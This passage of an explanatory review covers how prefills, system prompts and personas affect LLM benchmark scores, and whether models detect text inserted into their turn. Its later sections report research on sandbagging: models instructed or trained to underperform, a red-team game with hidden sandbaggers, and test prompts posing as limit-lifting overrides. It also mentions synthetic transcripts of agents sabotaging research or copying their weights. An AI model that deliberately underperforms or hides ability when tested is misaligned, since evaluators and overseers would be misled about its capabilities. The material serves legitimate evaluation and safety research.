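| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 74.8 | +6.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 70.7 | 78.0 | +7.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 50.4 | 65.3 | +14.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.9 | 75.7 | +25.9 |

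The averages in the two middle columns are calculated from the published scores on the 14 benchmarks, so they can differ from the published gains by a rounding error. By these averages, Gemma-2-9B came last without the prefill and second, behind Phi-4, with it, so the choice of scoring method can reorder a leaderboard.

The published figures for Zephyr and Phi-4 probably contain a mistake. On RACE, a reading test, the main results give Zephyr 87.3% with the default prefill, but its average over ten wordings, including the default, is 73.4% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Ten numbers with that average and spread can't include 87.3. Phi-4 has the opposite mismatch, and both mismatches also appear on ARC-Easy (science questions) and LogiQA (logic), so someone seems to have swapped the two models' entries on all three benchmarks. Swapping them back changes the average gains to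 about +2.8 for Zephyr and +7.9 for Phi-4, and Gemma-2-9B still moves from last place to second.

Scores fell in 7 of the 112 pairings of model and benchmark, mostly by less than three points, so Cappelletti and colleagues are nearly right to describe the improvement as consistent across all models and datasets. The one large drop was for Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The wording of the prefill accounts for some of this drop, since accuracy averaged 70.4% over the ten wordings, but that is still well below the baseline.

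For most benchmarks the wording made little difference. The ten versions ranged from "I choose:" to long sentences about careful reflection, and the standard deviation across them was usually below two points. On Moral Stories it was between about three and nine points, depending on the model. Wording may matter much more for prefills meant to draw out something a model withholds. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried ten prefills on each of three kinds of model trained to conceal something, such as the user's gender, and for two of the three the success rate depended heavily on the exact words. A single failed prefill of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

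### Which factor the prefill improves

Cappelletti and colleagues designed the prefill to fix the two faults of first-token scoring, which they call misalignment and misinterpretation. Misalignment occurs when the first token isn't an option letter, and misinterpretation occurs when it is one but is used as an ordinary word.

Standard first-token scoring hides the first fault. The grader compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so it always finds a most probable one, even if all of them are very unlikely. Every answer therefore formally counts as readable, and the fault appears as a grading mistake in the last factor of the formula. Both Gemma models, for instance, always began their answers with "The", so the grader was ranking letters that they were not about to write. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing yields about 25%, Gemma-2-9B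 scored 33.9% without the prefill and 72.1% with it.

To make the fault visible, Cappelletti and colleagues repeated the test on four benchmarks with the whole vocabulary allowed. An answer now counted as valid only if the single most probable token was an option letter, with up to two spaces or line breaks before it. The share of valid answers corresponds to $P(\text{readable})$, and dividing accuracy by it gives $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$. On MMLU, the figures without and with the prefill were:

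| Model | Valid first token (%) | Accuracy over all questions (%) | Accuracy when valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 → 99.3 | 6.4 → 64.0 | 67 → 64 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 → 97.0 | 61.7 → 66.1 | 72 → 68 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 → 61.9 | 21.6 → 40.7 | 78 → 66 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 → 41.2 | 8.9 → 37.0 | 83 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 → 99.2 | 0 → 71.4 | none valid → 72 |

Llama's accuracy rose tenfold while its accuracy on valid answers fell slightly. The prefill therefore raised accuracy by making more answers readable, and nothing in these figures suggests that it made the models know more. The last column rises in some cases and falls in others, probably because the questions on which a model starts with a letter without a prefill aren't a random sample.

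A prefill doesn't guarantee a valid token, either. Even after "my answer is:", Phi-4 was about to write something that wasn't an option letter on almost 59% of the MMLU questions. With the same prefill, it scored 79.7% instead of 37.0% under the standard method, which ignores every token except the option letters. On Social IQa, a test of social common sense, prefilling made valid first tokens rarer for two of the eight models. For Ministral-8B, the share dropped from 94.3% to 71.5%.

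The evidence on the second fault is more indirect. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens came right after a valid letter. They reasoned that a letter meant as an answer should have a predictable continuation, such as a full stop, while the article "A" can precede almost any noun. They then divided the count by the share of valid answers. For Llama on MMLU, the result fell from 4.38 to 0.05 with the prefill. Part of that fall is automatic, because the prefill greatly increased the share of valid answers. But multiplying each result by that share, as a percentage, gives about 42 different continuations without the prefill and about 5 with it, so the continuations did become much more uniform. This repair belongs to the last factor of the formula, because it removes cases in which the grader recorded a letter that the model hadn't chosen.

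### Confidence and free-form answers

Evaluators sometimes use the probability of the chosen letter as a measure of the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Cappelletti and colleagues measured this with the adaptive calibration error. For each of the $K$ answer options, they sorted the predictions by confidence and divided them into $R$ groups of equal size. They then averaged the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

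$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left| \text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k) \right|$$

The prefill lowered this error for all four reported models on all four benchmarks. Llama's error fell from 0.206 to 0.129 on MMLU and from 0.444 to 0.252 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. An average gap of 0.25 is still large, and Llama remained overconfident even when it was fully certain. Two other measures also mostly improved. Log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell in every case, while the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, got marginally worse in 2 of the 16 cases. Test scores don't show these changes because they depend only on whether each answer was right. The changes matter if the evaluator wants to use the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which answers to trust.

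Another comparison used free-form answers as the reference, with one of three other language models assigning each answer to an option. Scores from prefilled first tokens were about as high as scores from these answers, and sometimes higher, with a small fraction of the computation. But the classifying model was instructed to pick exactly one option, even if an answer supported none of them, so some of the cases where prefilling scored higher may reflect classification mistakes.

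With Llama-3.1-70B as the classifier, prefilled scores were noticeably lower than free-form ones only on MathQA (mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (harder science questions). Cappelletti and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning those questions require. A model that must give its answer in the next token can't work anything out in writing first. On these questions, the prefill makes the answer readable but lowers $P(\text{correct})$ below what the model could achieve with room to reason, so the score underestimates its ability.

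### Stronger models and prefilled reasoning

All eight models are small and far weaker than those that evaluators now test for dangerous capabilities. Newer models follow format instructions better, so a prefill has fewer formatting errors to correct. Many also rely on long reasoning, so a prefill that interferes with it can do more harm.

*Thinking Inertia* examined four more recent models, the largest of which were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It collected 22,748 answers that continued from an unfinished reply containing "The answer is". The grader looked for the answer in a marked box, but in 1,856 cases, or about 8%, the first box was empty, unclosed or held nothing the grader could use. The experimenters also had to check whether the models kept writing after the first box and whether a later box contradicted it, since a model can continue to reason after the prefill has forced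 an early answer.

When a model is prefilled with reasoning, the main difficulty is telling its own work from the work already in the trace. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. They had three stronger open models solve problems and write out their reasoning, then cut each trace into ten segments. They gave four weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. In one condition they closed the trace, so the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other they left it open, so it could continue reasoning.

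With the complete trace, the weaker models almost matched the stronger ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the remaining gap averaged 0.17 percentage points. The weakest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solves only 15.6% of these problems by itself, while the stronger models solve 70% to 84%. A score obtained this way therefore measures very little of the weak model's own mathematical ability.

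The partial traces show how the transfer works. When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, they usually failed until they had been given most of the trace. Among the runs in which the stronger model was right and the weaker one became right at some point, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, so the weaker models were copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of the first correct answers came before that point. Some of these were presumably on problems the weaker models could have solved without help, but accuracy generally rose with the length of the trace, so the partial working was useful too.

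The results differed on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct answers in the immediate condition came before the answer appeared in the trace. The weaker models also differed from each other before they had seen any of the trace, so they were relying partly on what they knew. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with many-part solutions, when the weaker models first answered correctly, they had seen on average 82.8% of the parts of the solution in the immediate condition and 37.7% when they could reason further.

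An evaluator who prefills reasoning from another source can use the same two checks, searching the trace for the answer and comparing closed traces with open ones. Passing both checks wouldn't make the score a measure of unaided ability. A half-finished proof, for example, contains no final answer but may contain an idea the model would never have had on its own. The prefill then raises $P(\text{correct})$ in the score formula by supplying information.

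Giving a model even a small part of a correct solution can change its score. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026), a model that reasons in ordinary text solved 53.1% of a set of school mathematics problems unaided and 57.5% when given the first tenth of a correct solution. But correct working doesn't always help. One variant, trained to reason in compressed numerical form instead of words, solved 35.9% unaided, 36.6% with a tenth of the solution and 30.3% with a fifth, though longer portions eventually helped.

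Poor or misleading reasoning lowers scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) swapped reasoning traces between languages on a mathematics test. Traces from languages with little training data reduced accuracy on questions in well-covered languages, while swaps in the other direction could increase accuracy. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) chose questions where models included a particular item in over 99% of their answers, then inserted a hint against that item into the reasoning. Two Qwen models then included the item in fewer than 15% of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% of answers after an extreme hint and, oddly, in 44% after a plausible one.

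Since text in the trace has this much influence, prefilled reasoning is cleanest when it uses the model's own words. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the prefill closed the reasoning section and opened a JSON object with an empty slot for the answer. The experimenters let the model produce one token and recorded the logits of the four option letters if they were among the 20 most likely tokens. Repeating this at different points in a trace shows when the model settles on an answer, and the evaluator adds only the empty slot to the text.

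## When the model recognises that its words were written for it

Most prefills contain words the model would not have written, which researchers call off-policy text. Evaluators using one usually assume that the model will continue it as it would continue its own words. If this is wrong, the score partly reflects how the model reacts to the inserted text.

The formula for next-token probabilities treats all earlier text alike, but a model can still learn to respond differently to text that resembles its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read their own answers to 20 prompts and each other's. They measured the entropy of the next token,

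$$H = -\sum_i P(i) \ln P(i)$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without chat training showed no such gap. For larger chat models, then, the assumption is already false at the level of probabilities, though a shift of this size need not change any particular answer.

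### Detection and resistance

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured two visible effects. In prefill detection, a model correctly reports that someone else put text in its turn. In prefill resistance, a model turns away from the direction the prefill set, whether or not it says that someone else wrote the text.

Detecting a prefill and resisting it can each happen without the other. Claude Opus 4.5 normally prefers a weekend in the countryside to one in the city. When the experimenters began its answer with praise for the city, it added more praise and then chose the countryside. Asked afterwards, it said that all the words were its own, so it had resisted the prefill without detecting it. In another case, an invented earlier turn recommended a manicured lawn. The model switched to a wildflower garden and explained a choice it had never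 made, saying that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued".

The reverse happened with an answer about snacks. The prefill favoured chewy gummies, and the finished answer apparently did too. But when asked, the model correctly judged that someone had tampered with the text, because it can't taste food and would normally have said so.

### The preference experiment

If a model refuses to continue a prefill about seizing power, it may have recognised that it didn't write the text, or its safety training may have caused the refusal. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues used 1,527 trivial choices, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept those on which it chose the same option all seven times. Of 75 combinations of model and provider, 23 reliably continued an unfinished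 sentence. Eight models also had the minimum of 327 stable preferences required for the main experiment. Opus 4.5 had 652.

The experimenters inserted a partial reasoning trace, about the first 25 words of the visible answer, or a complete earlier turn followed by a user request for one final answer. Some texts argued for the option the model usually chose, and others argued for the opposite one. In the main experiment, the tested model had written these texts itself when instructed to argue for a given option, so they were off-policy but not very different in style from its usual writing.

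After each answer, the experimenters told the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier words and asked for an immediate verdict of "me" or "not me". GPT-5 judged separately whether the answer had turned away from the inserted text. Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the texts that opposed its preference, depending on where they stood, and it never disowned text that really was its own. The full breakdown, in which the first column is calculated from the other published rates, was:

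| Inserted text | Detected and resisted (%) | Detected only (%) | Resisted only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reasoning | 24 | 11 | 25 | 40 |
| Opening of the answer | 7 | 28 | 12 | 53 |
| Earlier turn | 5 | 4 | 28 | 63 |

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning, but in about half of those cases it still said the words were its own. With a prefilled opening, it more often followed the text and afterwards said the text wasn't its own. Because the model gave this verdict after answering, these figures don't show whether it had recognised the text while writing.

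The other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing, yet all four resisted some prefills. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning, with few false alarms, when it could reason before giving its verdict. It detected less in every condition when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. The headline range of 9% to 35% is therefore a lower bound.

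The 95% figure may not apply to other kinds of prefilled reasoning. Closed models such as Opus 4.5 didn't accept text in their real reasoning section, so the experimenters put it in the visible answer, after a tag that labelled it as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag for a casual question. When it detected inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, such as this tag, 97% of the time. Reasoning placed in the proper section would not give the model this clue.

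### Why detection follows style and resistance follows preference

To find out what the models were reacting to, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted texts without changing the argument. This let them vary the style of a text independently of the direction of its argument.

For Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, and an opposing argument multiplied them by 1.7. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%.) An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while style made almost no difference once the analysis allowed for variation between questions. The other two Claude models followed the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the direction of the argument and not on the style.

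This is probably because the two measures involve different tasks. A model can judge who wrote a text by comparing the wording with how it usually writes. When it finishes an answer about weekends, it has to choose one option, and it tends to return to its usual preference no matter who wrote the opening. Part of the effect on resistance also comes from how resistance is measured. When the inserted text argues for the model's favourite option, a model that follows its own preference counts as complying, so it has almost nothing to resist.

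Two more experiments support this explanation. In the first, the model that wrote the inserted texts was shown five examples of the tested model's ordinary answers beforehand. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, while its resistance fell by less. The second used 331 questions about ethics and an AI's own goals, on which models hold firmer positions. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from about 49% to 87%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of foreign texts it disowned and the share of its own texts it claimed, fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Almost none of the resisting answers said the text was foreign. Opus 4.5 tended to blame the question or its own "overthinking".

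Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar split inside the models. The drop in entropy on a model's own text depends partly on an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Explicit reports of a prefill use a different mechanism, which becomes active just before the model answers. A model that says it wrote a prefilled text may therefore still have processed it differently from text it did write.

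### Longer transcripts

Tests of AI agents often insert a whole history of messages and actions. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another machine. After continuing each transcript, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages weren't its own. The experiment had no control for false alarms, because that would have required transcripts of Opus 4.5 really behaving this badly, which are hard to obtain. The result could therefore reflect a tendency to disown any serious misdeed, including its own.

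The tests with harmless transcripts could include the model's own work, and the results were erratic. Under one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored a balanced accuracy of 80% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the repairs and 74% on the chats. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the repairs dropped to 52% when it was asked to reason first, although reasoning had helped it in the preference experiment.

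Some of the apparent recognition came from a fault in the testing software. When Inspect, AISI's evaluation program, reloaded saved transcripts from GPT-5.2, it could add tags containing coded message identifiers. The tested model received these tags, but Inspect's viewer didn't show them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as proof that it hadn't written the text. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats, by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software repairs, and by less than 3 points on a set of other harmless agent tasks.

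Success also misled Gemini models and GPT-5.2, which were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, said that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned most of its own successful repairs. In a capability evaluation, a model might detect prefills mostly on questions it gets wrong. An evaluator could conclude that recognising the prefill harmed the model's performance, when the failure may instead have made the model more willing to disown the text.

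Models rarely mention foreign text unless asked. In a separate experiment, 14 models each continued 2,772 conversations, most of which had one assistant turn replaced with text from another source. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. When asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. But the original turns came from public datasets rather than from Opus 4.6, so the experiment tested whether a model notices a turn that doesn't match the rest of the conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing.

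### Earlier findings on altered reasoning

Cywiński and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion in a November 2025 post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). They edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rarely flagged the edits but were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

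Napa and colleagues then ran a broader test on graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro and AIME, using four open models that included Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the reasoning traces and asked the models which ones had changed. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that changes were possible, and even then they did only modestly better, often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three question sets, most results were indistinguishable from guessing even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models were also about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, which suggests they were noticing oddities rather than recognising their own work.

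These results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they seem to. In the preference experiment, the high detection rates came mainly from Claude models, and the open models detected almost nothing. Outsiders generally can't insert text into the real reasoning section of proprietary models, so neither Cywiński and colleagues nor Napa and colleagues could test them in this way. The evidence suggests that the open models seldom notice altered reasoning, but we can learn little from it about the strongest proprietary models.

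Foreign text can disrupt an answer even when the model doesn't report it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were answering simple factual questions. In all 19, the tokens that followed a swap became less predictable on average. Between 62% and 97% of the answers, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, but the models reported the substitution in fewer than 0.1% of answers. After "Rowboat" was inserted into its answer about the days of the week, one model apologised and said it had meant to write something else. This intervention is much cruder than a normal prefill, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary tests.

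### What carries over to capability evaluations

None of these experiments measured how detection or resistance changes a capability score, and a preference can't be marked correct or incorrect. The consequences for capability evaluations therefore have to be inferred.

One is that resistance can hide a gain. Suppose a prefill would raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 70% if the model always followed it. If the model resists on a share $r$ of the questions, and does as well on those as it would without the prefill, then

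$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - r) \times 30 \text{ points}$$

If $r$ were 0.486, Opus 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning, the measured gain would be about 15 points. An evaluator could then conclude that the prefill is half as effective as it is. The value of $r$ on a capability evaluation is unknown and probably depends on the prefill. "The correct option is:" doesn't favour any answer, so the model has little to resist. Prefills that commit the model to a claim or are meant to overcome a safety refusal carry more risk. The high resistance on ethical questions suggests that a model may begin a dangerous task as the prefill dictates and then return to refusing. $P(\text{attempts})$ would then stay low, and an evaluator who counted the abandoned answers as failures would underestimate the model's ability.

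Resistance isn't always a measurement fault, though. A model that abandons inserted reasoning because it contains a mistake has shown that it can correct the mistake, whether or not it realised that someone else had made it. In one example from *Process or Result?* (2025), changing one digit in the final product of an inserted multiplication led a model to give the wrong product, even though its answer also contained the correct steps. The model could normally solve this problem, so its failure to resist lowered its score.

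A foreign style may also lower a score. The most relevant evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which altered open models' own reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems. Paraphrasing the reasoning made it shorter and reduced accuracy, although a paraphrase is meant to preserve the content. The models usually recovered from inserted noise, but their reasoning could then grow to more than three times its normal length, which could cause failures in a test with a tight token budget. The harm from paraphrasing doesn't prove that the models recognised a foreign style, since a paraphrase can also lose details that the next step needs.

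It is also unclear whether stronger models cope better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* found that larger models recovered more reliably, but in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. The first paper also found that early interventions did more damage, which is a concern for prefills because they come first.

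Sandbagging is a more speculative risk. A model that detects a prefill could infer that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Napa and colleagues give such strategic behaviour as a reason to study detection, but they didn't look for it in their experiments.

### Checks for prefilled tests

Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure detection and resistance, report them separately, and make prefills more realistic when the stakes are high. They also advise evaluators to inspect the raw requests sent to the model for hidden metadata and differences in formatting. This inspection would have exposed the tags that Inspect added.

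In a capability evaluation, the evaluator should ask the detection question after the model has given its scored answer, and should also ask it about untouched answers to count false alarms. A warning at the start could distort the test. When Wang and colleagues put one in the system prompt, Opus 4.5's resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The share of answers counted as resisting also rose, from 1% to 12%, when nobody had altered the earlier turn.

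To test whether style matters, the evaluator can run the same questions with a second prefill that keeps the content but imitates the model's ordinary answers. If the score changes, the wording is affecting the result, even if the model never says that the text isn't its own. To check for resistance, the evaluator can grade the answers that followed the prefill separately from those that departed from it. The questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should compare each group's score with the score on the same questions without any prefill.

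## System prompts: setting the model's standing instructions

Evaluators use system prompts to state the answer format, encourage careful work or give the model a role, such as an expert in biology. A system prompt makes some answers more likely without fixing any of the words, as a request in the user's turn does. A prefill puts an evaluator's words into the model's turn, where the model may detect that it didn't write them. A system prompt avoids that problem because someone other than the model always writes it.

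### Position and authority

The system prompt comes first in the string, so it can affect how the model handles everything after it, including the user's question. But a model that works from left to right processes the system prompt without any information about the question.

The system prompt has authority because of how the model is trained, not because it comes first. If the system prompt asked for answers in French and the user asked for English, a program that merely continued text could answer in either language. Developers train models on conversations in which the system message gives an instruction, including some in which the user contradicts it, and reward answers that follow the system message. Control tokens around the system message mark which text has this status.

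Some models have had much more of this training than others. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six models roles to play and tested each role description in the system prompt and in the user's message. For Llama, which they class as strongly optimised for system prompts, a role did more good and less harm in the system prompt. For Qwen and Mixtral, the placement made little difference. Moving an instruction between the system prompt and the user's message can therefore change one model's score but not another's, which matters when an evaluator compares the two models.

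A role can also change whether a model attempts a task. When Hu and colleagues assigned a model the role of "safety monitor", the share of attacks it refused on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A shorter version of the role raised it by about half as much. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a similar line in the system prompt would lower $P(\text{attempts})$ and make the model look less able than it is.

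### Whose prompt a test runs under

A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI writes a system prompt for its own chat app. A company that builds an application on the same model writes its own prompt and sends it through the developer interface. An evaluator who uses that interface takes the developer's place, and the provider's app prompt plays no part in the test. (The provider may still add text of its own. OpenAI now calls the developer's text a "developer message" and keeps the system level above it for itself.)

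Most public benchmark scores come from tests of this kind, or from open models that the evaluator runs directly. These scores measure how the model performs under the evaluator's prompt, which can be very short. For one test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, the default prompt only told the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. If the evaluator writes no system prompt, the software may insert a default message. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the evaluator publishes the prompt.

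Capability evaluations usually benefit from leaving out the provider's app prompt, because it may contain safety instructions that stop the model from attempting the task. But the result is then weak evidence of how the app behaves. To test the app itself, an evaluator needs either the provider's prompt or access to the app.

### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Prompting advice often includes telling a model that it is an expert. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found 21 papers that used such roles, or personas, to improve performance. Fifteen of these tested only OpenAI models, and some had no comparison without a persona. The researchers then ran their own comparison on nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

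Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject mostly made no significant difference or helped a little. This was true of 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving significantly on 37% of the tasks when the persona matched the topic of each question fairly closely. Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11% when its persona had a very narrow specialism.

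The average effects were small. Each step up in the persona's specialisation, for example from mathematics to abstract algebra, added 0.8 percentage points. Each step up in education added 0.7 points, and each step towards the right subject added 0.2. A model that showed its knowledge only when addressed as an expert should have gained far more.

Hu and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy on knowledge questions. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the extra instructions engage the model's instruction-following training and make it worse at recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation. In one of their examples, a small Mistral model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35/36 chance of totaling at least 3. With a mathematician's persona, it claimed that nine outcomes give a total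 below 3, when only one does.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly used a single sentence, such as "You are an expert in biology", while Hu and colleagues had a language model write the persona descriptions, and the longer ones hurt performance more. Hu and colleagues also found gains on tasks where style and structure matter. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, long personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 points and lowered scores for coding by the same amount.

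For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona, whatever its field, raised the MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science. The gain can't have come from the expertise named in the prompt, but an evaluator who tried only the matching expert would have wrongly credited that expertise. Hu and colleagues think the added text itself triggered longer reasoning.

Irrelevant details in a persona can lower scores by more than expertise raises them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, and some scores dropped by almost 30 points. Effects were significant on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and larger models were no more robust. However, these figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name or colour, because they compare the score without a persona with the worst score among twelve names or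 six colours. The average loss across all names and colours was much smaller, but still significant.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that a persona's effects on accuracy can be small, uneven across questions and hard to predict. An evaluator therefore has little reason to expect a persona to improve accuracy, and should always run the test without one as well.

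### Prompts that tell a model to underperform

Instructions to do badly have much larger effects. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly under an ordinary instruction and 15.6% when instructed to underperform. The second score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have used its knowledge to avoid right answers. A score below chance is therefore a warning sign of deliberate underperformance, but checking for one would miss a model that aimed for 25%.

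Adding ordinary text to the end of the user's message to suggest real use instead of a test recovered 83% of the lost accuracy and brought the score back to about 51%. The model had therefore kept the ability even when its score dropped.

Taylor and colleagues measured a smaller drop in Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. It solved 82.3% of a set of school mathematics problems with a helpful prompt and 61.4% when told to imitate a very bad model such as GPT-2. Both losses are far larger than the usual gain from an expert persona. Lowering a score is easier because the model only has to follow an instruction to answer badly, whereas a higher score requires ability that it wasn't already using.

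### The sandbagging game

An evaluator can find an instruction to underperform by reading the prompt. Taylor and colleagues studied a harder case, in which training has built the underperformance into the model's weights. They organised a game between two teams. The trainers prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The testers had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which tests, without knowing how the trainers had prepared the models.

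Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, sandbagged. The trainers started with Llama-3.3-70B and taught both to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B under certain conditions, so that they would make the mistakes of a weaker model. The other three were benign (they didn't sandbag) but had features meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a model with 73 billion parameters.

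In the first phase, the testers had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, change any part of the prompt and examine the models' activations, but they couldn't train the models. They could also compare each model with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they knew was benign. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, science questions, noughts and crosses, and Intercode CTF, a set of 78 challenges from "capture the flag" hacking competitions.

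Most of the testers' predictions came from prompting. They used few-shot prompting, which shows the model solved examples first, and added sixteen other texts to the default system prompts:

- Three told the model to underperform, for instance by imitating a weaker model.
- Three were religious: a prayer for wisdom, Psalm 15, and Psalms 1 to 18.
- Five encouraged effort, for example by promising 1,000 points for a correct answer or claiming that another AI had already failed.
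- Two posed as administrative overrides that lifted all limits on performance.
- Three assigned the persona of John von Neumann, Richard Feynman or the programmer John Carmack.

The testers used odd system prompts, such as a psalm or an instruction to fail, because they reasoned that gains from these would be stronger evidence of hidden ability than gains from "try harder". Better instructions can improve any model, but a benign model shouldn't get better at programming after reading a psalm, and certainly not after being told to fail.

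Contrary to this reasoning, unrelated texts also raised the benign models' scores, and some of these models did slightly better when told to underperform. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the trusted copy of Llama was a poor guide to how much another benign model should gain. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew and the trusted Llama did. Because Oak gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, the testers estimated a 75% chance that it was sandbagging on them.

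| Model | What it really was | Testers' overall probability of sandbagging (%) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92 | No |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25 | No |
| Maple | Benign | 91 | No |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking challenges | 93 | Yes |
| Yew | Benign | 95 | No |

The testers judged one model out of five correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. The rules may have pushed their estimates up, because a win required at least 90% on every sandbagging model. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since they were more suspicious of its general reasoning (92%), where it wasn't sandbagging, than of the hacking challenges.

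One of the larger gains came from adding a transcript of a successful game of noughts and crosses to the prompt, which raised the share of games Maple won or drew from 5% by default to 48%. The testers took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the gain did not require any hidden skill at the game. The opponent always played the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the moves in the transcript. The transcript also showed the correct format for a move, which reduced formatting errors.

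After the game, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of prompting on tests where a model was sandbagging and on tests where it wasn't. Prompting became informative only when they compared each model with the original it was trained from, because the sandbagging models generally gained more from prompting than their originals did. An outside evaluator rarely has an earlier version that is equally capable and known not to sandbag.

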